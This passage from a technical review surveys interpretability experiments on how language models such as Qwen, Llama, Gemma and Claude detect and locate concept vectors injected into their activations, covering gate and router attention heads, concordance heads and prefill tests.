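Here h_T and h_t are the two streams at that layer, and the matrix W combines the head's query and key computations.

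A head therefore cannot read states from an arbitrary layer. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to the output of layer 20 at token 30. Heads in layers up to 20 read token 30 as it was before the injection. A head in layer 21 receives the vector almost intact, while a head in layer 40 receives whatever remains after 19 more layers have added their outputs. An earlier state stays available only if the stream still carries it or if a head in a lower layer has copied it into another column.

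An injection leaves a token's keys and values unchanged in the layers below it, so the model could compare the token's states from below and above the injection, though nobody has found a model that does this. At a later token position, attention heads in lower layers could retrieve the unaltered state, heads in higher layers could retrieve the altered one, and an MLP could check whether the altered state is a plausible continuation of the unaltered one.

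An experimenter can test whether the network compares a stored state with something else in the context, or only carries it forward, by holding the stored state fixed and changing the other item. If a stored "bread" vector makes "yes" more likely regardless of the rest of the context, carrying it forward is enough to explain the result. If the vector's effect on the answer reverses when the word "bread" in the context is replaced with "painting", some part of the network must be combining the vector with the word.

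Attention patterns alone can't settle whether a model detects injections by reading stored states, because attention can pick up a trace of an injection that the model doesn't report. Macar and colleagues found that in Gemma, stronger injections draw more attention to the injected tokens even for the concepts the model reports least often.

### Injections in an earlier turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their earlier-turn injections to isolate transport. They added the concept vector in layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector, asked about an injected thought, supplied the start of the reply, "The answer is", and measured the probability that "yes" came next. The model had therefore written no text that the vector could have influenced.

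The document that raised Qwen's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% explains how keys and values carry earlier states forward and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's study. On clean runs, with nothing injected, the probability of "yes" stayed below 1% with or without the document. Length and a positive tone don't account for the rise. Qwen's average accuracy across injected and clean runs was 70% with this document and at most 57% with any of the other documents of similar length.

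The logit lens gave a different result from the output. The gap between injected and clean runs appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% on injected runs. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in another format, so the signal may exist well before layer 48. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider Gemma's gate features a plausible counterpart to the late weakening but have not looked for such features in Qwen.

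Several results are consistent with the injected concept simply persisting, without the model comparing anything. Qwen did best, at 84%, when the document was filler text and the question asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injections. Falsely telling it that the researchers had finetuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Injection barely affected responses to control questions with clear answers, but it shifted responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these responses shifted more than responses to the question about injections.

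The model could also identify which of nine concepts was present by giving its number in a shuffled list. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Because the model answered with a number, a simple bias toward writing the concept's name can't explain these results, but a leftover "death" trace could still draw attention to the word "death" in the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that identification was best in a condition where detection was at chance.

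The informative document does not help every model either. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with it, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it.

### Finding the injected sentence

Asking a model to locate an injection avoids the general push toward "yes" that explains Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues gave this model ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a vector at the tokens of one of them. They started the model's reply with "It is located in SENTENCE" and took the most probable number from 1 to 10 as its answer. They injected each vector into all ten sentences in turn, so a bias toward one number or sentence could not raise the score.

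The model was right 88% of the time with an injection at layer 2 and strength 5, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and at or below chance from layer 11 onward. Accuracy at comparing the strengths of two injections followed a similar pattern, peaking at 83% with injections at layer 3 and falling to no better than chance in layers 15 to 30.

Hahami and colleagues studied how information about an injection's location reaches the end of the prompt. They injected at layer 2 into one of five sentences, then measured which sentence gained the most attention from the last token in each attention head. In layer 3, it was the injected sentence for all 32 heads on every trial. Heads in layers 4 to 8 matched the injected sentence on 67% to 97% of trials, and heads in layers 20 to 31 matched it on 37%.

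The perfect score in layer 3 is less remarkable than it looks. These heads are the first that can read the injection, and at that point only the injected sentence's columns differ from the clean run. Attention weights add up to one, so if the injected sentence gains any attention, every other sentence loses some, and the head counts as correct. Hahami and colleagues take chance to be a fifth, but a head that responded in a random direction would be right half the time. The fact that all 32 heads moved the same way is still informative, but it suggests that a strong disturbance attracts attention in general, rather than that a few heads specialize in detecting one.

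Hahami and colleagues measured attention but did not intervene on it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* intervenes on attention in three other setups and finds that redirecting the attention of one or two heads often changes which position the model reports.

In informal experiments with five sentences, the model's answer also depended on the question. Gemma 3 27B located the injected sentence 98% of the time with an injection at layer 18 of 62, compared with 20% by chance. Qwen2.5-14B named the injected sentence on 89% of trials when asked about injections, but on only 5% when asked which sentence it preferred. So the vector seems to make the sentence stand out, but it does not make the model choose that sentence for every question. When asked which sentence was most abstract, Qwen chose the injected one 90% of the time, perhaps because the vectors contrasted specific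 words with general ones.

Odd text had a similar effect without any injection. Both models named a sentence full of typos as the injected one on every trial, and a sentence in French on 87%. When one sentence had typos and another had the injection, the models chose the one with typos 94% of the time and the injected one 6%. A model that picks whichever sentence differs most from its neighbors would behave this way. It would need to compare the sentences, but it would not need a record of what its own activations should have been.

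### Why early injections are easier to locate

Hahami and colleagues attribute the layer dependence to two competing processes. Attention carries the trace to the last column, and later layers slowly turn it into an answer. With the injection at layer 2, the logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the residual stream's direction drifts back toward that of the clean run, and the part of the disturbance along the injected vector decays roughly exponentially. On this account, a late injection fails because too few layers remain to use it before it fades.

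This explanation works for injections near the top of the network but much less well for those in the middle. Accuracy was already at chance for injections at layer 11, even though 20 layers remained above it and reaching the plateau took about 18. Accuracy falls even earlier in OLMo 3 32B, which Rubin and colleagues found much worse at locating injections at layer 6 than at layer 0, although 57 layers remained after layer 6. Recovery is also an odd explanation for why late injections fail, since early injections have more layers in which to fade before the output.

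Which layers contain the useful heads may matter more than how many layers remain after the injection. A head in layer 5 cannot read an injection at layer 11, so if the heads that pass on a sentence's location are mostly in the lower layers, most of them cannot read a later injection. In Hahami and colleagues' measurements, the heads that tracked the injection best were in layers 3 to 8, which hints at this pattern. But they injected only at layer 2 for that analysis, so those heads may have done well just because they came soon after the injection.

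Injection size is a less serious concern. Hahami and colleagues did not scale their vectors to the norm of the residual stream, which usually grows from layer to layer, so a given injection strength is a relatively weaker disturbance in later layers. However, they tested localization at strengths up to 20, and Rubin and colleagues still saw the fall when they kept the relative size constant.

### Disowning a prefilled word

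Prefilling means writing the start of a model's reply for it. Lindsey used this technique to test whether a model checks its words against what it had been about to say. Claude reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", and then asks whether Claude meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude typically answers that it was an accident.

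Lindsey then reran the conversation with the "bread" vector added at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The measure was the share of 50 sentence-word pairs on which the model called the word unintended. Three controls narrow down the cause:

- The vector for some other random word served as a baseline, to check that the effect needs a match between the vector and the prefilled word.
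- Adding the matching vector only at the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the word.
- Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten the text.

The effect was largest with injections slightly more than halfway up the network. Injecting two-thirds of the way up, which worked best for injected thoughts, had no effect here. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

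The filled-in word is the same with either vector, and the verdict depends on whether the vector matches it, so the model is comparing the word with something, though it is less clear what. Lindsey describes two extremes. The model could work out afresh from the text what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it had already stored. Since the text didn't change, working from the text alone would have given the same verdict as before. But the model might also do something in between. It might reread the sentence's altered columns, where "bread" now looks like part of what the sentence is about, and find the word a natural response. Accepting the word may even be correct in a sense, because with the vector in place Claude might well have said "bread" unprompted.

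### Concordance heads

For the comparison itself, Lindsey suggests a kind of attention head that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and traced how it reached its answer. They found two sets of heads that link the color word to "banana": concordance heads, which attend to "banana" when the color fits, and discordance heads, which attend to it when the color doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then match that against "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

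The score formula explains how a head can check a match. The residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the features' activations and fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions. In a concordance head, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. In a discordance head, the signs are reversed. Concordance heads also write "plausible properties of things" into the stream, which leads to "Yes", while discordance heads write "discordant statements", which leads to "No".

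Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering a "yellow" feature and raising a "red" one on the query side of these heads only. The answer flipped to "No", even though the text still contained "yellow". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention. They guess that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

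The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they are not specific to fruit. If W maps a vector x to λx, a query and a key that both carry x score λ|x|², which is positive when the eigenvalue λ is positive. The eigenvalues are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. A concordance head therefore tends to attend to content that resembles what is already in its own column.

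In Lindsey's version, the query carries the word in the reply and the key carries the word the model had been about to write. If the reply contains "bread" and the stored prediction was "painting", the match fails. Injecting "bread" beforehand changes the key so that it matches the query. Because a head reads earlier token positions only at its own layer, the prediction must have formed there by that layer, which is at least compatible with an effect that peaks near the middle of the network. However, nobody has yet traced these heads in the prefill experiment, and the examples from Haiku involve comparisons between words rather than between a word and an intention.

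### Swapping the stored prompt

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, changed the stored states directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). In a system message, they told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer, analyze its answer, and end with a verdict.

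The researchers then overwrote the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the paired prompt.

| Answer already in the conversation | Stored prompt replaced | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A food the model chose itself | "Think of a food" → "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled → prefilled |
| Prefilled text about haggis | "Think of a food" → "Describe haggis" | Prefilled → not prefilled |

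The same "haggis" states push the verdict in opposite directions depending on what the answer says, which transport alone can't explain. The false alarm in the first row appeared in all eight topics, though not at every time the researchers tried the swap. They tested the second row on the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills. In those topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth.

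The swap worked even when it came after the whole answer, which leaves the answer's own keys and values unchanged. So the model seems to make the comparison when it starts to assess its answer, rather than relying on a mismatch it detected while processing the answer.

For this task, G. and Lindsey ruled out surprise, an obvious candidate for such a note because Llama represents how unexpected each incoming token was. They split the change that the swap made to the attention output into two parts, one along the surprise and entropy directions and the other containing everything else. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. Surprise also failed to explain how models locate noise and dropout in the experiments of Fornasiere and colleagues.

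G. and Lindsey interpret the stored states as the model's intention. Llama does settle on a topic early. Over 50 runs of each open prompt, its choices were far more concentrated than the base model's. But swapping the stored states replaces the question along with any intention. "Describe haggis" names the topic, so the model could be detecting only that an essay on pizza doesn't answer the question. The experiment shows that the model compares its answer with the stored prompt, but not whether the comparison relies on an instruction or a plan. Lindsey's prefill test avoids this problem because it keeps the text the same.

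### Could the same comparison detect an injected thought?

A concordance head needs something on the query side to match. In the injected-thought test, the model hasn't written about the concept yet and the question doesn't name one, so a head could hardly search for "bread" if nothing in its own column is about bread.

A discordance head is a better candidate. Its query could carry the subject of the conversation and its key the injected concept, and the attention score would rise when the two fit poorly, as "red" and "banana" do. This would be the same comparison with context as in the first hypothesis, but done by attention instead of an MLP. The head would also have to avoid responding to the many ordinary words that have little to do with the subject. And it would not meet the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, since it might respond the same way to a strange word in the text.

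The attention resets in Gemma 3 27B produced no evidence that the model depends on such heads, but its answering column already contains the vector, so it may not need to retrieve it from elsewhere. Such heads would matter most when the vector was present only in an earlier turn. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not identified the components behind their result, so Qwen could be comparing the stored concept with the conversation, or could equally be only passing the concept along.

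## Gate heads and router heads in three smaller models

When the vector is never added at the token position where the model answers, only attention can carry information about the injection to that position. Zou and colleagues built a simple task with this property and searched Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B for the attention heads involved. In each model, they found groups of 32 "gate heads" about halfway up the network. These heads influence whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two "router heads" slightly higher up influence which position the model reports. The gate features in Gemma 3 27B also influence whether the model reports an injection, but they are units of an MLP transcoder, not attention heads.

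### The ten-token task

The prompt lists ten labeled words ("TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore" and so on), and the model answers with the label of the injected word or "none". The researchers take whichever of these eleven answers has the highest logit at the first output position, so the answer cannot depend on text the model has already generated.

The vector enters one word's column early in the network, at layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two models, counting from zero. These layers gave the best localization.

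They repeated the test with digits, letters and number words as labels, each in the usual order and shuffled. Shuffling the labels prevents a model from succeeding by always pairing the sixth place with the same label.

| Model | Injected word located, mean (range over label sets) | Correct "none" without injection, mean (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
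| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

Guessing would score 10%. These results are for the 300 concepts that each model located best in screening. The ranges are wide, and with shuffled digits Llama hardly uses "none", naming a position on 87% of the prompts without an injection. Llama's averages over the six label settings, here and below, include the shuffled digits.

### "Whether" before "where"

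Before intervening on any heads, Zou and colleagues checked what information the last column of the prompt contains at each layer. They split injected trials into those that ended in a position and those that ended in "none", took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, and measured how far other trials lay along it. The two groups begin to separate in the middle layers.

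They also sorted the same activations into ten clusters by similarity alone and checked how well the clusters matched the ten injected positions. The match is poor in the lower layers and improves sharply at a single layer, which is layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in Llama and 29 of 48 in Gemma. By then, the activations already indicate to some extent whether the model will report a position. The order of these two signals is not strict, because the clusters match the positions better than chance one layer before the jump.

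The researchers therefore searched for gate heads in the layers where the two groups separate, and for router heads around the jump.

### Selecting 32 heads together

Unlike Hahami and colleagues, who only measured attention, Zou and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs, always at the last token of the prompt. Their gate-on test starts from a clean run and gives selected heads the outputs they had in an injected run:

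z = z_clean + m (z_injected − z_clean)

Here z is a head's output, and m is 1 for selected heads and 0 for all others. The gate-off test instead starts from an injected run and returns the selected heads to their clean outputs.

Choosing the heads is hard because testing them one at a time can miss a group whose members compensate for each other, and there are too many groups of 32 to try them all. Zou and colleagues trained a score for each head instead. At every training step, the 32 heads with the highest scores get m = 1, and the model runs with their outputs replaced. The training then adjusts the scores as though each head's m could vary continuously, which shows whether increasing it would help. The model's weights stay fixed.

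Gate-on training favors heads that raise the position labels relative to "none", and gate-off training favors heads that lower them. During gate-on training, the researchers also pointed the router heads at the correct position, so that the search would select heads for their effect on whether the model reports a position, not on which position it reports.

The tests then used concepts and words that the training had not included. These are the shares of trials on which the model named any position, right or wrong, averaged over the six label settings:

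| Run | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean, with injected gate-head outputs | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injected, with clean gate-head outputs | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| Injected | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |

Resetting the gate heads removes 85% to 94% of the injection's effect on the reporting rate. Patching them into a clean run reproduces 60% to 86% of that effect.

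Some effect was expected, because training selected the heads for it. Their success in the other five label settings is more informative, because the selection used only ordered digits. Random groups of 32 heads from the same layers also had less effect on validation trials. But the learned groups clearly beat random ones in every model and both directions only when they had more than 16 heads, so the effect seems to depend on many heads.

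Thirty-two heads are 3% to 4% of all the heads in each model, but 14% of the heads in the layers searched in Qwen and 25% in Llama and Gemma. The gate-on and gate-off searches produced different lists of 32 gate heads for each model, with 16 to 18 heads in common. This overlap is well above chance, since two random selections would share about 5 heads in Qwen and 8 in Llama and Gemma.

The choice of layers seems to matter less. In Gemma, the researchers repeated the search over layers 12 to 27, more than half of which lie below the original range. A random choice of 32 heads would include about 18 from those lower layers. The gate-on search selected 5 from them, and the gate-off search selected 2.

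Zou and colleagues did not test the heads on an ordinary question that also allows "none" as an answer, such as which of ten words is a fruit. The gate heads might therefore control the choice between "none" and a label for any such question.

### Finding the router heads

Zou and colleagues found the router heads with a simpler search. They replaced the output of each head in the network during an injected run with its clean output, and measured how much less often the model named the right position. For most heads, this made almost no difference. The largest drops came from two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma, all in the layer where the position clusters appear. On correctly answered trials, the outputs of these heads also form separate clusters for the ten positions, while the outputs of other heads in the same layer largely overlap.

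An injection makes the router heads attend more to the token after the injected word than to the word itself. In the list "TOKEN 5: suppress TOKEN 6: assurances", for example, an injection at "suppress" draws their attention to the second "TOKEN". This requires at least two steps. The vector enters only the column for "suppress", so attention in some lower layer must first carry information about it into the next column, where it changes the key that the router heads respond to. The researchers did not identify the heads that do this first step.

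The researchers tested whether the router heads' attention determines the answer by injecting an activation at one candidate position and forcing these heads to attend only to the token after another candidate position.

| Model | Names the new position | Names the injected position | Names another position | Answers "none" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 32.9% |
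| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 5.5% | 30.8% |

When Qwen or Llama names a position, it is nearly always the one the attention was moved to. That position had no injection, so the router heads can get its location from what the token there ordinarily stores. This suggests that the injection changes a key, which attracts the head's attention, and the value stored at that position supplies the location. Gemma must have other sources of location information, because with ordered digits it still named the injected position more often than the new one (46.7% to 35.5%).

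### Combining gate and router outputs

The last column can receive information about the injection's location from the router heads without the model reporting it. Zou and colleagues tested this by setting the router heads to their outputs from an injected run and keeping the gate heads at their clean outputs. In an otherwise clean run, this changed the rate of position reports by only a few points, from 10.6% to 14.1% in Qwen, from 37.2% to 42.7% in Llama, and from 12.2% to 9.8% in Gemma. In an injected run, the rates were 24%, 46% and 26%, far below the usual 62%, 75% and 76%.

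Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles are not fully separate. Adding the injected outputs of the router heads to those of the gate heads raised the rate of position reports in a clean run from 36.2% to 50.3% in Qwen and from 42.7% to 61.7% in Gemma. In Gemma, the gate heads also seem to act partly through the router heads. Injected gate outputs produced position reports on 62.6% of trials when the router heads' outputs could change, but on only 42.7% when the researchers held those outputs at their clean values. This makes sense because the gate heads are in lower layers, so they can change the column from which the router heads compute their queries.

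In the clearest test of the two roles, the researchers patched a clean run with the gate heads' outputs from an injection at position i and the router heads' outputs from a different injection at position j.

| Model | Names i (gate) | Names j (router) | Names one of the other eight | Answers "none" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | about 33% | about 26% |
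| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | about 16% | about 39% |

When the model names a position, it usually names the router heads' position. It names the gate heads' position little more often than an average unrelated one, and in Llama slightly less often. So the gate heads' outputs seem to indicate that something happened, with little usable information about where. The result is least clear in Llama, which names an unrelated position almost as often as the router heads' position. Many of these answers are probably the false alarms that Llama also gives without an injection.

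### What an injection changes in a gate head

A gate head can respond to an injection because the stored states have changed or because its own query has. If the second hypothesis is right and detection depends on reading stored states, the change in the stored states should contribute more to the response. Zou and colleagues separated the two contributions algebraically.

At the last token, a head's score for an earlier token t is

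s_t = K_t · q / √d

where K_t is the key stored at t, q is the last token's query, and d is the number of entries in each. The injection changes the key if a trace of it has reached column t. It also changes the query if lower layers have already brought a trace into the last column. With primes for the injected run, the change in the score is

Δs_t = (K′_t · q′ − K_t · q) / √d

Now write K′_t as K_t + ΔK_t, and q as q′ − Δq. The two copies of K_t · q′ cancel, which leaves

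Δs_t = (ΔK_t · q′ + K_t · Δq) / √d

The first term comes from the changed key and the second from the changed query. Suppose the key and query each have one entry, so d is 1, and the injection raises the key from 2 to 3 and the query from 3 to 4. The score rises from 6 to 12. The key term accounts for 1 × 4 = 4 of this increase and the query term for 2 × 1 = 2. The split slightly favors the key term because that term includes the part of the increase that exists only because both changed (1 × 1 here).

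The head's output splits in the same way. The output is the average of the stored values V_t, weighted by the attention weights a_t and multiplied by the head's output matrix W:

Δo = W Σ a′_t ΔV_t + W Σ Δa_t V_t

The first sum is the effect of the changed values, weighted by the injected run's attention. The second is the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the original values.

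Zou and colleagues subtracted each term from the gate heads in injected runs and measured how often the model still named the right position. They used the heads from the gate-on search and ordered digits as labels.

| Removed from the gate heads | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Query term | 43.6% | 67.3% | 83.1% |
| Key term | 32.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% |
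| Attention term of the output | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Value term of the output | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |
| Both output terms | 1.4% | 49.8% | 2.6% |

Changes in the stored values matter most, followed by changes in the stored keys and then changes in the query. This fits the hypothesis that the answer depends on reading stored states. Without the key term, Qwen and Gemma still locate the injection on about two-thirds as many trials as usual, which suggests that the gate heads do not depend mainly on shifting their attention toward it.

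In Llama, by contrast, removing both output terms takes away the heads' entire response to the injection, but the model still names the right position on 49.8% of trials. The gate-on search selected these heads because they can produce reports in a clean run, which doesn't mean they are necessary in an injected run. In Llama, other heads evidently provide enough of the same information.

### Why models locate some concepts better than others

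The same split helps explain why accuracy varies between concepts. Zou and colleagues compared 100 of the well-localized concepts with 100 that the models located much less often (1.7% of the time in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma). A well-localized concept might cause larger changes in the stored keys, or its changes might be no larger but match the gate heads' queries better.

To compare size and match, the researchers used singular value decomposition. Take the changes in the keys at the ten tokens that follow the candidates, and write them as a table with one row per token. The decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a size, a direction of length one, and ten weights that specify how much of this direction each row contains. A head's response to one pattern is then a product, leaving out the constant factor 1/√d:

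response at token t = size × (direction · query) × weight of t

A large change in the keys has no effect on the score if its direction is at right angles to the query. The first pattern alone accounts for 65% to 81% of the squared response, so the researchers concentrated on it. These are the averages for well-localized concepts divided by those for poorly localized ones:

| Quantity | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
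| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the first pattern | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Its match with the query | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Share of the response at the right token | 2.31 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Resulting score change at the right token | 5.31 | 1.76 | 2.34 |

The key changes in the two groups differ more in how well they match the query than in size, which is the result Zou and colleagues emphasize. The queries are almost equally long in both groups, so the difference in match comes from the queries' direction relative to the key changes.

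In Qwen and Llama, the groups differ even more in how consistently the response falls on the right token (third row of the table). On this measure, a response spread evenly over the ten tokens would score 0.32. Qwen's poorly localized concepts score 0.38 and its well-localized ones 0.88. For the poorly localized concepts, the response either spreads over several tokens or changes sign from trial to trial, and a better match with the query would not fix either problem.

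These differences matter because a token's attention weight grows exponentially with its score. In Qwen, the score at the right token changes by an average of 1.70 for well-localized concepts and 0.32 for the others. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, changes of these sizes multiply the token's weight by about 5.5 and 1.4, respectively.

The changes in the stored values show a similar contrast. The five largest patterns are 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for well-localized concepts, but match the attention weights 1.13 to 3.85 times as well. Removing these five patterns from each gate head lowers the rate of correct answers from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. Removing all the other patterns lowers the rate by at most four percentage points, so a few patterns account for nearly everything the gate heads contribute.

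The evidence on alignment itself is only correlational. The researchers did not change the match between keys and queries to see whether accuracy would change too. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because they trained the mask on well-localized concepts, which would favor heads whose queries match the changes those concepts cause.

If alignment matters, the gate heads detect only a limited set of directions, which would explain why the same models rarely locate random vectors of equal length.

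### Why Gemma 3 27B showed no critical head

Macar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Gemma 3 27B, where no single attention head looked critical and the MLP at layer 45 mattered most. But the two groups tested their models on different tasks.

| | Zou and colleagues | Macar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | Gemma 3 27B |
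| Tokens with the vector | One word in a list | The end of the prompt and the answer |
| Injection layer | 0 or 3 | Usually 37 of 62 |
| Answer | A position or "none" | A free-form answer about whether there is an injected thought |
| Tests of attention | Groups of 32 heads, and every head singly | Classifiers on 50 heads, and whole layers one at a time |

The most important difference is probably which tokens receive the vector. Macar and colleagues follow Lindsey's procedure, which keeps adding the vector while the model answers. They also say that the earlier-turn experiment of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues differs from theirs because it does not apply the vector to newly generated tokens. The column that produces the first word of Gemma's answer therefore contains the vector, and the MLPs in that column can respond to it directly. In the ten-token task, the vector is in one earlier column,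 and only attention can carry its effects to the answer.

Heads could therefore be essential in one experiment but not in the other, even within a single model. This is an inference from the two designs, because neither group has moved the injection from one set of tokens to the other while keeping everything else the same.

The task also makes a difference. A model needs information from other columns to name the vector's position. Gemma 3 27B only had to report whether there was an injected thought and what it was about, and its answering column contained enough information for both.

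The methods for finding heads also differ, which alone could explain part of the disagreement. When Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time, most barely changed the model's accuracy, and only the router heads stood out. They found the gate heads by selecting 32 heads together. A search for one critical head could therefore miss the gate heads even in the three smaller models.

Resetting a whole attention layer, as Macar and colleagues did, could also miss such a group. The gate heads are spread over four to eight layers, and no layer contains more than 11 of the 32 heads in any gate-off group, so resetting one layer would leave most of the group in place.

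The injection layer could also matter. Gemma 3 12B's gate heads lie between 44% and 58% of the way up the network. If Gemma 3 27B has similar heads at the same relative depth, they are in layers 27 to 36, below the usual injection at layer 37, so they can't respond to it. But resetting single attention layers still had little effect when Macar and colleagues injected at layer 29, below most of this range, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

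The heads and the MLP features could be parts of a single process, in which attention brings traces of the injection into the answering column and MLP features there turn them into an answer. A commenter discussing *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggested something similar, with attention heads acting as upstream routers for the MLP features. The findings don't rule this out, since Macar and colleagues conclude that Gemma's attention layers contribute collectively, and Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs. The gate heads' outputs at the last token might, for example, suppress features that promote "none", much as evidence carriers suppress the features that promote "No" in Gemma 3 27B. Testing this would require measuring the heads and the features in the same model during the same task.

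## One general monitor or several narrow circuits

Researchers have tied each component traced so far, such as the gate features in Gemma 3 27B or the gate and router heads in three smaller models, to a single task. It is unclear whether the same components matter for other questions about the model's internal state. Lindsey describes two extremes. A model might keep a general representation of its "thoughts" and use it to answer any question about them, or it might have a separate circuit for each task, perhaps borrowed from a function unrelated to introspection. Lindsey favors separate circuits and reports no evidence for the general representation.

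### What the two accounts predict

| | One general monitor | Several narrow circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer where injections work best | Similar for all tasks | Can differ from task to task |
| Disabling a component | Disabling the monitor impairs every task | Impairs one task and spares the others |
| Training on one task | Improves the others | Improves little else |

These predictions are loose. Two tasks could use the same monitor but require different steps afterward, since naming a concept involves different steps from saying "yes". Training could also build a shortcut for one task and leave an existing monitor unchanged. Conversely, narrow circuits could look like one mechanism because they all use the same ordinary components, such as attention heads that copy concepts from one token to another. Results are therefore more informative when one change affects mainly the first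 task and another affects mainly the second.

### Telling a thought from a text

One of Lindsey's tasks tests whether a model can keep an injected concept apart from the words it reads. Lindsey injects the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the tokens of an ordinary sentence. In one version, the model has to name the word it thinks about while reading the sentence, and in the other, it has to copy the sentence.

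A copy counts as correct only if it matches exactly. A grading model scores the reported word by picking its closest match from ten words, including the injected one, so guessing would score 10%. Each Claude model tried 50 sentence-word pairs, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. Every model did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injection therefore doesn't simply make the model misread the sentence as being about bread.

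Lindsey suggests that different attention heads retrieve the text and the "thought", perhaps early-layer heads for the text and middle- or late-layer heads for the "thought". This would make copying the text easy, because heads below the injection layer read token representations that the injection has not changed.

Alternatively, both kinds of information could sit in the same layers but along different directions. Suppose a copying head computes its values with a matrix W, and W maps the injected vector v to zero. Then

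W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv = Wh

and the head passes on the same values as before, whatever the strength α. If its keys also ignore v, the injection can't affect the copy at all. Another head, whose matrices preserve v, could retrieve the concept from the same column.

In either version, the model mainly has to connect the instruction with the right heads. Lindsey doesn't consider this sophisticated, since models have to select mechanisms this way for many tasks. The ability could come from learning to predict what characters in a text would say about their own thoughts. It also depends on the prompt's wording. The Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

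### Different best layers in Claude

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the injected-thought test and the thought-versus-text task both work best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network. But the prefill experiment, in which the model disowns a word that someone else wrote into its reply, works best with injections slightly past the halfway point.

The comparison between the prefill and thought-versus-text tasks is fairly well controlled, because both use the same prompt format and the same kind of vector, and both inject at the tokens of the sentence. They differ mainly in whether the model has to report a word or judge one already in its reply. Lindsey concludes that the model may report its "thoughts" and check them against its output in entirely different ways.

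The other two tasks share a best injection layer, but this is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Both scores require the model to name the injected concept, so both would peak wherever the injected vector is easiest to name, even if the model noticed injections in some other way. The best injection layer also shows only where a disturbance has the largest effect on the answer, and the circuit itself may be in a different layer.

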